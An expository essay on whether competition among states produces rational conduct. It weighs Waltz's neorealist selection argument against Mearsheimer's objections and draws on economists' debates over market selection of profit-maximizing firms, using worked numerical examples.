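# Does international competition make states behave rationally?

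## The question and three meanings of "rational"

Neorealism is a theory of international politics that traces recurring patterns among states, such as alliances and wars, to the lack of any authority above them and the large differences in power between them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in 1979 in *Theory of International Politics*. He argued that states' conduct can look prudent over time even if governments don't reason well, because states that misjudge lose ground or disappear and the rest copy those that succeed.

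States often make bad decisions, so it is surprising to expect competition to make them rational. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points to Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany. Each tried to dominate its region, a policy that Waltz himself thought self-defeating. States also err by doing too little. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to combine effectively against Germany in the 1930s, and Hitler conquered much of Europe.

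Scholars disagree about whether Waltz assumed that states are rational. Keohane, in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, lists rationality as one of three assumptions that realists have shared since antiquity, and he includes Waltz among those who use it. Mearsheimer says that Waltz rejected the assumption, and quotes him: "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." In a reply to critics that Keohane printed in the same volume, Waltz wrote that he and Keohane differed only semantically. He said that nobody should expect "nicely calculated decisions" from political leaders, but that competition gives most states enough incentive to behave sensibly. Much of this disagreement arises because "rational" has at least three meanings.

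### The world of states as neorealists describe it

Neorealists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce agreements. This does not imply chaos, since states under anarchy still sign treaties and mostly trade in peace. But a state whose ally breaks a promise has no court to turn to whose rulings police would enforce. Waltz calls this a self-help system.

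He also assumes that states want at least to survive as independent units, and that some may want to rule everyone. Mearsheimer points out that the theory also needs states to be uncertain of one another's intentions. A state that wants to survive, cannot call for help and cannot be sure what its neighbors intend has good reason to watch their strength relative to its own.

The theory is mostly about great powers, the states with enough capability to shape the whole international system. Waltz gives more weight to their number than to their ideologies or forms of government. In a later article, he argued that states provide for their security differently when the number of great powers falls to two or one. He also argued that nuclear weapons changed how states protect themselves but left anarchy in place.

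The balance of power is the distribution of strength among these rivals. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, used the phrase both for an equilibrium and for any struggle over power, and Keohane blames this double usage for contradictions in Morgenthau's theory. Waltz is more exact about what states can do when one of them grows threatening: build up their own forces (internal balancing), form a coalition (external balancing), or join the stronger side in the hope of sharing the spoils (bandwagoning). He thinks bandwagoning is unwise because it strengthens a state that may later turn on the joiner. He expects balances to form repeatedly, whether or not anyone wants them.

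The quality of state decisions matters for the theory as a whole because a coalition against an aggressor forms only if enough threatened governments notice the danger and act on it. Mearsheimer asks why anyone should count on that if great powers are foolish as often as Waltz allows. He also argues that a sensible state surrounded by possibly reckless ones cannot rely on deterrence or on its allies, so it has reason to build up power and even to consider preventive war. This makes the world more dangerous than the one Waltz describes.

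All of this treats a state as a single actor with one set of aims, which political scientists call the unitary-state assumption. The assumption is plainly false, since a government consists of ministries, generals, parties and leaders who want different things. Waltz defends it as a simplification that suits a theory of the international system. He leaves the internal workings of states to a separate theory, much as economists keep separate theories of markets and firms. But the simplification leaves out domestic politics, where, on Mearsheimer's reading of Waltz, much bad policy begins. A powerful interest group or a leader with an ill-advised agenda can override sound strategy.

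### Three standards

Conduct has *as-if rationality* when it matches what a prudent calculator would do, whatever the motives or reasoning behind it. For neorealists the calculator's goal is survival, so the test is whether a state did what would have kept it alive. A small country that stays out of a ruinous war because its king has a religious horror of bloodshed meets this standard, since a shrewd strategist would also have stayed out.

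*Coherence* means that a state's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes and one consistent set of probabilities, whatever its goal. This is close to the meaning Keohane takes from neoclassical economics, in which a rational government has "consistent, ordered preferences" and then calculates which policy serves them best. To be consistent, a government that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

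One person can usually rank options consistently, but a government may fail to do so even if each of its members does. Suppose a neighbor is arming, and the government can arm in response, seek an alliance or offer concessions. Three ministries each rank these options, and the cabinet decides by majority, with one vote per ministry.

| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
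| Defense | Arm | Ally | Conciliate |
| Foreign affairs | Ally | Conciliate | Arm |
| Treasury | Conciliate | Arm | Ally |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. Foreign affairs thinks an arms race would provoke the neighbor. The treasury likes concessions because they are cheap, but it would rather pay for the country's own army than sign an open-ended promise to fight someone else's wars. When the cabinet compares the options in pairs, defense and the treasury prefer arming to an alliance, defense and foreign affairs prefer an alliance to conciliation, and foreign affairs and the treasury prefer conciliation to arming. Each option loses to another, so the cabinet has no first choice.

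If the cabinet votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the official who writes the agenda decides the policy. If the cabinet can reopen the question, it can also cycle through the options. It might start with an alliance, drop the treaty in order to arm, sell the tanks in order to conciliate, and then give up on conciliation to return to its old ally. It would then be back at its original policy, having lost money and some of the ally's trust.

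Such a cycle is not inevitable. This one depends on the treasury ranking the alliance, the middle course, last. If the treasury ranked the alliance second and arming third, the alliance would beat both other options and the cabinet would have a stable preference. A president who overrules the cabinet also removes the cycle, since the state's ranking is then the president's. Treating the state as a unitary actor therefore assumes a consistency that its institutions may not produce.

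Probabilities can clash in the same way. Suppose the army plans on a 60 percent chance that the neighbor attacks within a year, while the treasury plans on a 60 percent chance that it does not. The army spends $60 million on fortifications that will be worth $100 million if the neighbor attacks and nothing otherwise. The treasury spends $60 million on a border trade zone that will be worth $100 million if peace holds and nothing otherwise. Neither estimate is unreasonable, but by acting on both, the government has spent $120 million on projects that will be worth $100 million whatever the neighbor does.

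*Process rationality* concerns how a government reached its decision. Mearsheimer and the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, who argue that most states are rational most of the time, call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from deliberation. Mearsheimer gave an earlier version of the idea in a 2009 article, where he wrote that rational states know their surroundings, try to gauge how others will respond, compare strategies by their costs, benefits and likelihood of success, and look beyond the immediate effects. They still make mistakes, because rivals hide their strength and nobody knows beforehand how an army will fight. He distinguishes these mistakes from foolish ones, in which a government ignores relevant information or gives weight to information that hardly matters.

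No government can weigh every option, though. Keohane draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention use rules of thumb and settle for a good enough result. Anyone who judges states by how they make decisions must therefore decide how much thinking is enough, and the share of states that count as rational will depend heavily on that choice.

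### Where the standards part ways

In an invented example, a state faces a rival that is growing stronger. The state has an 80 percent chance of surviving as an independent country if it fights now and a 60 percent chance if it waits. Its government wants the state to survive but makes no effort to think the choice through, and draws lots instead. It draws the lot for fighting, and the state wins.

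The decision to fight meets the as-if standard, since a prudent calculator would also have fought, but it clearly fails the process standard because the government drew lots. Drawing lots can be sound strategy against an opponent who would exploit a predictable move, but this government had no such purpose. Whether it appears coherent depends on how many of its decisions an observer sees. One lucky choice is consistent with a sensible ranking. If the government faced the same odds ten times, however, it would fight in some years and wait in others, and no stable ranking could explain the difference.

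Suppose a careful government faces the same choice. It collects intelligence, debates the matter, arrives at roughly the right odds and fights. It loses, as one such state in five will, and a foreign army occupies its capital. Its process was good and its choice was coherent. It also behaved as a prudent calculator would have with the information available at the time. With hindsight it did not, because waiting might have saved it and fighting did not. The as-if standard is ambiguous about which information to use, and this matters for an argument about competition because conquest depends on results rather than on the odds beforehand. If the test is whether a state's conduct in fact served its survival, the careful state fails, even though the lazy one passed.

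Over many cases, careful states do become more common, but slowly. If 100 careful states and 100 states that draw lots face this choice, 80 of the careful states survive. Half of the lot-drawing states fight and half wait, and 70 of the 100 survive. The careful states' share of the population rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent, so nearly half of the survivors decided by lot.

Both of those states wanted to survive. The people of Melos, at least in the usual telling, wanted to stay free even more than they wanted to survive. Melos was an Aegean island that Spartans had settled. In 416 BC, during the long war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian force of 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers arrived to demand its submission, according to Thucydides in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914 edition). The Athenian envoys would not discuss justice. Their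 position, as Bosworth (2013) summarizes it in *The humanitarian aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, was that the Melians were the weaker party and in no position to appeal to moral or religious norms. The Melians refused to give up the freedom of a city that had stood for seven hundred years. The Athenians besieged the town, took it, killed the men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery.

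If the Melians knew what was coming and chose it, they were coherent. They ranked freedom with honor above survival without it and kept to that ranking under pressure; their final answer begins by saying that their resolution has not changed. By the as-if standard, with survival as the goal, they failed completely, since submission would probably have kept them alive. Whether they meet the process standard depends on how it is defined. If process means only careful thought about how to reach one's own ends, they may meet it, since a people can deliberate well and still choose to die free. They fail if the standard follows Mearsheimer, who includes survival in his definition of a rational state.

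The usual telling simplifies the text. In the same final answer, Thucydides has the Melians put their trust in the fortune the gods had sent them so far, and in help from Sparta, "and so we will try and save ourselves." They hoped to keep both their freedom and their lives. On this reading their mistake, if it was one, lay in their estimate of the odds. Coherence requires only that beliefs agree with each other, so it can't rule out that kind of mistake, though the process standard might. The Melians had a reason to expect rescue, since Sparta would not want to be seen abandoning its own colonists, but the Athenians had told them it would not come because Athens controlled the sea. Careful people could disagree about whether the Melian theory was credible in 416 BC, which suggests how hard the process standard can be to apply even when the deliberation survives in writing.

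"Competition makes states rational" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. If it means that states come to act in ways that help them survive, researchers can test it against the record of which states survived and what they did, without knowing what any minister was thinking. If it means that states become coherent, researchers need a series of choices by the same government in similar conditions, and some sign that rivals punished it for inconsistency. If it means that governments get better at making decisions, researchers need records of their deliberations, such as minutes and memoranda, because a poor process can still produce a good result.

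Waltz made only a loose form of the as-if claim. He wrote that most states would behave sensibly and become "sensitive to costs," a phrase he borrowed from the political scientist Shai Feldman, and that for convenience this could be called an assumption of rationality. He did not say that governments would come to reason better. Mearsheimer finds nothing in Waltz's writings to suggest that he thought states had learned to act more strategically over time, and reports that Waltz said at a 2008 conference that "state learning is not impressive."

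## Waltz's argument from selection and socialization

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argues that competition can make states' conduct look prudent even if governments do not learn to reason better. He thinks it affects states roughly as a market affects firms. Many shopkeepers never calculate a marginal cost, but those whose prices don't cover their expenses eventually close. Someone who visits the street ten years later will therefore find mostly sensible prices and may credit the owners with more foresight than they have. Economists such as Armen Alchian made this kind of argument around 1950, using biological evolution as their model, and Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's reasoning to them.

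### How competition changes conduct

Selection is a change in the mix of behaviors among states because some states disappear or lose rank while others persist or rise. It can happen without any state changing its own behavior. If three of ten kingdoms neglect their armies and stronger neighbors absorb them, the average kingdom is better defended than before, even though none has recruited more soldiers.

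In socialization, a state changes its own behavior by imitating other states or in response to pressure to conform. Waltz's example of imitation is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. Other continental powers copied it after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. His example of conformity is the early Soviet government, which scorned ordinary diplomacy when it came to power but was practicing it within a few years.

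Rival states punish a foolish state by invading it, winning away its allies or growing faster than it does. Waltz's readers often say that the system punishes foolish states, which is shorthand for these actions by rivals. Rivals act for their own reasons, so a foolish state can escape punishment if its rivals are busy elsewhere or are foolish themselves.

Selection is slow without imitation. Imagine a system of 100 states, 20 of them prudent and 80 not, in which 5 percent of the prudent states and 15 percent of the others disappear each generation. These rates are invented and generous to selection, but prudent states still need thirteen generations, or more than three centuries, to become the majority, and by then only about 20 states are left. If one in ten of the surviving imprudent states also copies the prudent ones each generation, prudent states become the majority after four generations,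 with about 60 states left.

Selection also provides the examples that states imitate, because governments look for models among the states that have survived, especially the strong ones. The danger of falling behind gives them a reason to look. But imitation can also interfere with selection. Once every major army has a general staff, having one no longer distinguishes winners from losers, and states rise or fall for other reasons.

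None of this shows that the conduct that spreads will be prudent, which depends on what "prudent" means. According to Rendall's summary, the states that Waltz expects to flourish put expedience before ideology, limit their dependence on others and refuse to cooperate when their partners would gain more. They also care more about keeping their position than about maximizing power. In Mearsheimer's account, Waltz never recommends war as a way to gain power and thinks it has seldom been worthwhile since 1789.

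Bismarck's record is hard to reconcile with this picture. Waltz admires his policy after 1870, when he worked to preserve the European balance. Mearsheimer notices that Waltz does not extend this admiration to the three earlier wars that Bismarck launched, which turned Prussia into Germany. Yet winning those wars is what made other governments want a Prussian general staff. Even if states do copy what works, they may not end up with the cautious habits Waltz had in mind, because the success they copied here came from starting wars and winning them.

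### The argument in five steps

Waltz's argument seems to need four premises, though he does not list them. The last line below is the conclusion.

1. States behave differently from one another, and each keeps its habits for long enough that the consequences catch up with it.
2. Imprudent conduct costs a state more than it costs the state's rivals.
3. Those costs eventually destroy the state or lower its rank.
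4. Other states copy the ones that do well.
5. Prudent conduct therefore comes to prevail.

Selection can change how states behave only if something durable, such as an institution or a tradition, carries a state's habits from one set of leaders to another. If prudence came and went with each change of government, the states that disappeared in one decade would be those that happened to have foolish leaders at the time, and nobody could infer from their disappearance how the survivors would behave in the next decade.

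The losses have to be relative to rivals for a similar reason. Two rivals that each waste a tenth of their income on useless forts are both imprudent, but neither falls behind the other. A state with a bad policy can even gain ground if its neighbor's policy is worse.

The premise that competition eliminates states looks weakest today, since few modern states cease to exist. Waltz replies that great powers resemble large firms, which seldom go bankrupt but do rise and fall in rank.

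Waltz's argument doesn't require states to think at all up to the point where a state loses its independence or its rank. If a king consults an oracle before every war, whether he keeps his throne depends on what the oracle tells him to do, not on how he reached the decision. This part of the argument entitles Waltz to say that he needs no assumption of rationality.

Imitation seems to require more of a government than selection does. The government has to notice who has succeeded, work out which of the winner's practices was responsible, and then carry out the practice at home. After 1870 a French officer could have credited Prussia's victory to its general staff, its conscripts, its railways, its artillery or Bismarck's success in keeping France without allies. A government could also copy something that had not contributed to the victory, such as the Prussian spiked helmet. Still, a government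 needs less understanding to copy a practice than to invent it. It can benefit from a general staff without knowing why one works, provided it copies enough of the arrangement to include the useful part.

A government may also act prudently because it sees that blunders are harmful and avoids them before it has suffered from any. Waltz's argument relies on this as well as on selection, without always separating the two. He had this kind of foresight in mind when he wrote of incentives to behave sensibly. But an incentive works only on someone who can foresee the consequences and cares about them, so here he was relying on at least a moderate amount of rationality. Rendall remarks that most of Waltz's successors dropped the evolutionary reasoning and simply assumed that states rationally pursue security, and that Waltz himself sometimes seemed to do the same.

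### How much the argument promises

People use "Waltz's argument" to mean either the weak claim that states tend to suffer for imprudence or the much stronger claim that most states become prudent.

The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. Suppose that in every generation a quarter of the great powers try to dominate their regions, and all of them lose. Imprudence would always bring punishment, but a quarter of the great powers would still be imprudent, because new ones would keep adopting the losing policy. To get from the weak claim to the strong one, Waltz needs the survivors' habits to persist and spread to other states through copying faster than new recklessness arises.

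Waltz's writing supports both the weak and the strong reading of his argument. In *Theory of International Politics* he wrote that "those who conform to accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top." This is a claim about which states do well, and it could be true even if few states conform. Rendall reads Waltz in this weak sense when he discusses Melos. A city that chooses defiance over survival is an anomaly for anyone who thinks that states rationally maximize their security, he argues, but not for Waltz, who expects only that imprudent states will suffer for it. But Waltz told his critics in 1986 that most states would behave sensibly, which is close to the strong claim. He also expected balances of power to form repeatedly, which is hard to explain unless a good number of the states involved behave prudently.

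Waltz probably meant that enough states are prudent enough of the time for the overall patterns to hold. This position is reasonable, but it leaves open how many states are enough.

### Whether the theory needs rational states after all

Keohane thinks that a theory like Waltz's has to assume rationality. Waltz starts from states' wish to survive and their situation under anarchy, and deduces that balances of power will form. To infer how states will act from that wish and situation, the analyst must also assume that governments choose sensible means to their ends. The assumption also serves as a baseline. When events depart from it, the analyst can ask whether misperception, poor information or irrationality was the cause. Morgenthau used it this way while knowing that it was false as a description, and one of his aims in writing was to make leaders more rational.

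Selection is Waltz's partial substitute for this link between situation and action. It could explain why, after several centuries of war, the surviving great powers habitually watch one another's armies, but not why a government that sees a rival's fleet double in size responds within five years, which is too soon for selection to have eliminated the states that fail to respond. To respond out of habit, the government must already have a habit that suits the new danger. An inherited habit may work as well as calculation when the danger resembles old ones. But nuclear weapons had no precedent, so habit alone would have given governments little guidance, and someone had to think about how to respond.

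Keohane says in a note that he had become more skeptical of the value of assuming rationality since writing the essay on Waltz that the volume reprints, and that he would rather build theories on actors who settle for a good enough result. He also cites findings that such actors, taken together, can produce substantially different outcomes from perfectly rational ones. These findings are a problem for Waltz too, because if small departures from rationality in each state can add up to a large difference for the whole system, competition that makes states only roughly sensible may not be enough for his theory.

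### The quarrel over foreign policy

Waltz usually defends his theory by saying that it concerns international outcomes, such as the formation of balances, and leaves the foreign policy of particular states to others. He says that it can identify conditions that make war more or less likely but cannot predict the outbreak of a particular war. *Horses for Courses*, a 1996 article by the political scientist Colin Elman, challenged this limit and asked why neorealists should not predict foreign policy as well. As Mearsheimer quotes him, Elman saw no problem in doing so as long as the number of wrong predictions did not grow too large.

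Waltz (1996) answered in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* that his theory could not explain foreign policy, writing that his "old horse cannot run the course and will lose if it tries." His theory explains why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences, whereas a theory of foreign policy would explain why they behave differently. He also went through the ways Elman thought neorealists might stretch his theory.

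One proposal was to sharpen the theory's concepts. Stephen Walt had done this when he argued that states form alliances against threats, a more exact prediction than that they balance against power. Waltz objected that threat depends partly on what a particular state is like, so Walt had changed the theory into another one. Elman also described neorealists who leave out domestic politics and settle for predictions that are only probable. Waltz replied that no such people exist, and that Elman had confused a theory with an analysis. Forecasting what France will do next year takes a great deal of information about France, which no realist denies, but very little of that information can go into a theory of international politics. Waltz also rejected adding a few domestic variables, because a theory is not a collection of variables. Whoever adds one has to show how it fits with the rest, and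 he said nobody had done so.

These are fair points about what theories are, but they limit what Waltz's theory can explain. In the same article he concedes that it can explain a state's behavior only when outside pressure outweighs the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens." This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the theory explains why similarly placed states behave alike. Perhaps outside pressure is weak in any one decision but always pushes in the same direction, so its effect shows up over many decisions, much as a slight bias in a coin shows up over a thousand tosses. That reading reconciles the two statements, but it means that only a long record of decisions can test the theory.

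The comparison with markets has a similar drawback. In a perfectly competitive market, as Waltz describes it, a firm must do what its situation requires or go out of business. Competitors soon copy any better design, and an economist can predict firms' behavior precisely without knowing anything about them. But Waltz says his own theory draws on oligopoly, where a few large firms can manipulate the market and maneuver among their competitors. Economists can say useful things about such firms, he writes, "but nothing for sure." Great powers are also few and large, so the comparison fits, but it implies that they can make mistakes and survive.

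If competition makes states prudent, that prudence would have to appear in their foreign policy. But if Waltz makes no claim about what any given state will do, then blunders don't count against his theory unless someone first says how many would be too many. Neither side has done so, and Mearsheimer concedes that nobody can say precisely how much foolish behavior to expect under Waltz's theory or under rival theories that assume rationality.

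### Mearsheimer's objections

Mearsheimer's first objection is that a theory is of limited use if it cannot account for what the great powers do. To explain the outbreak of either world war, Waltz has to add a theory of domestic politics, although he spends much of his book criticizing scholars who look for causes inside states. Other realists have combined the two kinds of explanation. Barry Posen argues that states follow strategic logic when they face a serious threat, but that their military organizations lead them into poor policies when they feel safe. Jack Snyder blames interest groups, which he thinks sell bad ideas more easily where a few of them share power than in democracies. Mearsheimer does not object to such books, but he takes them as an admission that realism alone cannot explain what the great powers do.

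The best answer is that every theory leaves things out, and that this one was meant to explain what Waltz calls "a small number of big and important things." A theory of tides does not fail just because it cannot predict which boats will sink. Waltz would also welcome a single theory of domestic and international politics, but in 1996 he said that no one had even suggested how to construct one. This answer seems good enough as long as the big things turn out the same whatever individual states do.

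Mearsheimer argues that outcomes depend largely on what great powers do, and that foolish ones may fail to form a balance. None formed against Prussia between 1862 and 1870. One eventually formed against Hitler, but Mearsheimer thinks it almost didn't. In his view, Germany would have kept control of much of Europe if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. After the invasion, Germany came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war that autumn. He adds three cases from Stephen Van Evera in which no effective coalition formed and one power came to dominate its region: Rome, the Qin dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere in the nineteenth century.

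A Waltzian can reply that a balance needs only enough prudent states, so the outcome may be more predictable than the behavior of any one of them. Suppose an aggressor faces five other great powers, and any three of them together could stop it. If each has a 70 percent chance of joining a coalition in time, and each decides independently, then at least three will join about 84 percent of the time. This is an advantage of theories about outcomes, and Mearsheimer's argument omits it. But if each state has only a 40 percent chance of joining, a sufficient coalition forms just 32 percent of the time, which is less than the chance that any one state joins. The reply therefore works only if states are prudent more often than not, which is nearly the strong claim. Real governments also don't decide independently. Each would rather let the others do the fighting, so they tend to hesitate together.

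The same objection applies to Waltz's claim that a multipolar system, with several great powers, is more prone to war than a bipolar one, with two. The years from 1914 to 1945 appear to support this claim, but Europe was also multipolar from 1815 to 1914, and Mearsheimer counts only four wars among its great powers in that century, with none from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914. He sees a more serious problem in the fact that, by Waltz's own standards, both world wars began with German bids for hegemony that no prudent government would have made. If so, German leaders and domestic politics caused the wars, and the number of great powers had little to do with them.

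A Waltzian can reply that a reckless state caused the war, but that such states cause wars more often when there are several great powers. It is then harder to know who threatens whom and who will deal with the danger, so a reckless state is more likely to find its opponents divided. This is plausible, but it turns the claim into one about frequencies, and there have been only a handful of great-power systems to compare.

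Mearsheimer's remaining objection is that reckless states give sensible ones reason to build up power or even strike first. He suggests that Britain, France or the Soviet Union would have done better to launch a preventive war against Germany in 1936 than to let Hitler grow stronger. In 2009 he applied the same logic to China. If great powers are often foolish, he argued, the United States should not count on a rising China being wise, and should take risks to keep its lead. Such precautions will make the reckless state feel more threatened and act more aggressively.

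Waltz could answer that if a state arms heavily in case others are reckless, it will look reckless to them. Its neighbors cannot see its motives, so they will form the same coalition against it that they would form against a conqueror. This limits how much power a sensible state should seek, as Mearsheimer accepts when he says that going as far as hegemony would be self-defeating on Waltz's theory. But it does not refute the case for acting early against a Hitler. A Waltzian may have to accept that case, which would somewhat weaken the argument from selection. If restraint is the best policy among prudent neighbors, but gaining power while there is time is the best policy among reckless ones, then what counts as prudent depends on a state's neighbors, and prudence is not a single kind of conduct that could gradually spread through the system.

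Mearsheimer concludes that the theory may be most valuable as advice about how states should behave. Charles Glaser, a realist whose views are close to Waltz's, presents his own theory as advice because he thinks states choose badly too often for it to describe their behavior. But advice also depends on facts. Warning a government against seeking hegemony makes sense only if governments that seek it usually suffer for it, which is the weak claim again.

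## Whether markets select rational firms, and how states differ

The economists whose reasoning Waltz borrowed had faced a similar problem. By the 1940s, Rendall recounts, there was growing evidence that firms did not maximize profits. Several people usually shared a decision, and managers had goals besides profit. Some critics doubted that a firm with few competitors could work out its marginal revenue and marginal cost, the extra income and expense from one more unit of output. Yet standard price theory assumed that firms made these calculations. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman tried to defend the theory's predictions by arguing that competition could produce the predicted outcomes regardless of how managers thought.

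### Three versions of the as-if argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that no one can follow the instruction "maximize profits" when results are uncertain, because each action has a range of possible profits. If one investment offers a higher average return and another offers a lower average return with less risk, neither is the maximum.

Armen Alchian argued that a firm's survival depends on realized profit, not maximum profit. Firms that take in more than they spend survive and the others disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. He wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

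Alchian imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might credit them with foresight, although they were merely lucky. If the gas stations move to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course.

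An economist who knows where the gas is can therefore predict the traffic without asking the drivers. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every factory owner tells an interviewer he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average surviving firm will use less labor per machine, as price theory predicts. Similarly, cabinet minutes full of bad reasoning would not refute Waltz's claim about selection.

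Luck also makes survival poor evidence of skill, which Alchian illustrated with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if heirs took over from the players, about a dozen after a thousand. Someone who saw only those pairs might credit their success to skill. Likewise, a state's survival for centuries is weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many states started out and what risks they ran.

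Enke and Friedman claimed more. Enke wrote in 1951 that economists could predict overall results "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits." But he also compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night while equally clever flies die outside. In his view, the survivors had done something satisfactory, but not necessarily the best thing or for the right reason.

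Friedman compared a firm to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and collisions. He thought a firm whose conduct was far from maximizing would not stay in business, just as a player who couldn't get roughly the right result would not be an expert. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) quotes his 1953 argument that a firm prospers and expands when its behavior happens to match informed maximization, and otherwise loses resources and lasts only if outsiders supply more.

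*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian's claim is much weaker than Friedman's. Alchian argued that selection leads to relatively better results, whereas Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms optimize. Waltz's statement that most states will behave sensibly lies somewhere between the two. Alchian's version would be easier for Waltz to defend, but it implies less about how rationally states behave, because the best of several reckless great powers could still be reckless.

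### Penrose and Winter

The economist Edith Penrose attacked this use of biology in 1952. She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them on purpose. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, shows that she also objected on political grounds, because such analogies made the growth of firms seem natural, even inevitable, and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had likened a big business to a prize rose that a gardener grows by cutting off the buds around it.

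Her political objection is a good reason not to assume that a conquered state deserved to fall, but it does not show that selection fails to occur. Her question about purpose, which was where competition comes from if entrepreneurs do not seek profits, bears more directly on how selection works. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied in 1953 that she had confused the profits people intend with the profits they realize, and that only realized profits determine who stays in business.

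Alchian's reply explains how competition selects among firms, but not why firms compete. If shopkeepers were content to share customers and never cut prices, a badly run shop could last as long as a well-run one. This objection applies less to Waltz, because he assumes that states want to survive. Still, wanting to survive is a weaker motive than wanting to outdo a rival, and states that all wanted only to be left alone might put little pressure on one another.

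Penrose also doubted that competition was harsh enough. Animals produce more offspring than their habitat can feed, so many must die, but she saw no similar process that would keep creating more firms than could survive. Rendall argues that this point applies even more strongly to states, since far more states have been created than destroyed in modern times.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, challenged Friedman's version of the selection argument. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter as trying to identify the circumstances in which competition could select maximizers. One candidate is a market in which firms pay for their own growth. The most profitable firms then have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate.

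Winter and Richard Nelson later saw a difficulty with this. Successful firms change the market as they grow, so the rule that was most profitable before may not be most profitable afterward. Suppose factories that use a lot of electricity have the lowest costs while power is cheap. Their owners build more of them, which raises the price of power until factories that use less have the advantage. Neither type is more efficient in all conditions. The same problem applies to prudence among states if, as Mearsheimer's objections suggest, the best policy depends on how reckless a state's neighbors are.

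### When competition rewards accurate beliefs

Economists have since worked out some of these circumstances mathematically. Blume and Easley built a model in which each firm has one owner and buys inputs today for the goods it will sell tomorrow. Firms can't borrow, so they pay for inputs with money they have earned and kept. Some firms choose the most profitable production plan they can afford, and others follow different rules. The model supports Friedman to the extent that a non-maximizing firm's share of capital shrinks toward zero if its owner is as patient as the maximizing firm's owner and the maximizing firm keeps earning a distinctly higher return.

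But the result depends on patience as well as skill. In the model, an owner's prospects depend on the return on her investment multiplied by her discount factor, the value she places today on a dollar next year. Suppose Anna turns each dollar into $1.10 and values next year's dollar at 90 cents, for a product of 0.99. Ben turns each dollar into only $1.06 but values next year's dollar at 95 cents, for a product of about 1.01. If these figures persisted, Ben would eventually drive Anna out of business, although she runs the better firm, because he spends less of his income and reinvests more. A badly governed state that puts more of its income into its army might outlast a better-governed neighbor for a similar reason.

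Even when only profit-maximizing firms survive in the model, the economy may not settle into the efficient textbook equilibrium. The firms' growth changes prices, the new prices change which firms grow, and output can cycle or fluctuate chaotically. The economist Tjalling Koopmans anticipated part of this problem. He argued that if selection is economists' reason for believing that firms maximize profits, they should put selection itself into their theories and work out the consequences. Waltz's theory is open to the same criticism, because showing that the surviving great powers are prudent would not by itself show that a stable balance forms among them.

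The most favorable result for the as-if argument concerns traders in financial markets. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth if markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on or insure against every possible event.

An example with two traders betting on repeated tosses of a fair coin illustrates why. Both save the same share of their wealth and split their bets between heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. One correctly thinks that heads and tails are equally likely, while the other expects heads 70 percent of the time. Each head raises the second trader's wealth by 40 percent relative to the first's, and each tail lowers it by 40 percent. After one head and one tail, his relative wealth is 84 percent of what it was (1.4 × 0.6), and after ten of each it is about 17 percent.

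This result can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that investors cannot bet on some outcomes. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with wrong beliefs grow richer and keep firms that do not maximize profit in existence by continuing to invest in them. Mistaken investors can prosper, for example, by saving more because they exaggerate the danger of a slump.

International politics looks much more like an incomplete market. A government that distrusts its neighbor cannot buy insurance against invasion, because no court could make the insurer pay. It also cannot profit from another government's overconfidence by making small daily bets against it. A government can therefore be wrong about military strength for decades and suffer no losses from the mistake until it fights a war.

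Market selection can also favor firms that do not maximize profits. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, models an entrepreneur who raises money from investors for a business with unpredictable earnings. If she maximizes the expected value of the dividends, her firm is certain to fail eventually. Other ways of running it also attract investors and give it some chance of lasting forever. If new firms behave in enough different ways, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximize expected dividends.

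Money held in reserve pays owners no dividend, so a firm that does the best for its owners pays out everything above a certain reserve. Sooner or later, a run of bad years will exhaust any limited reserve. A firm that hoards cash is safer but serves its owners less well.

Waltz can accept this result more easily than Friedman, because Waltz takes survival as the goal and a hoarder is good at surviving. But it is a problem for anyone who wants competition to make governments serve their own ends well. A country might be right, by its own values, to prefer a slightly higher risk of conquest to permanent conscription, yet such countries would still become rarer over a long enough time.

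### Badly run firms that stay in business

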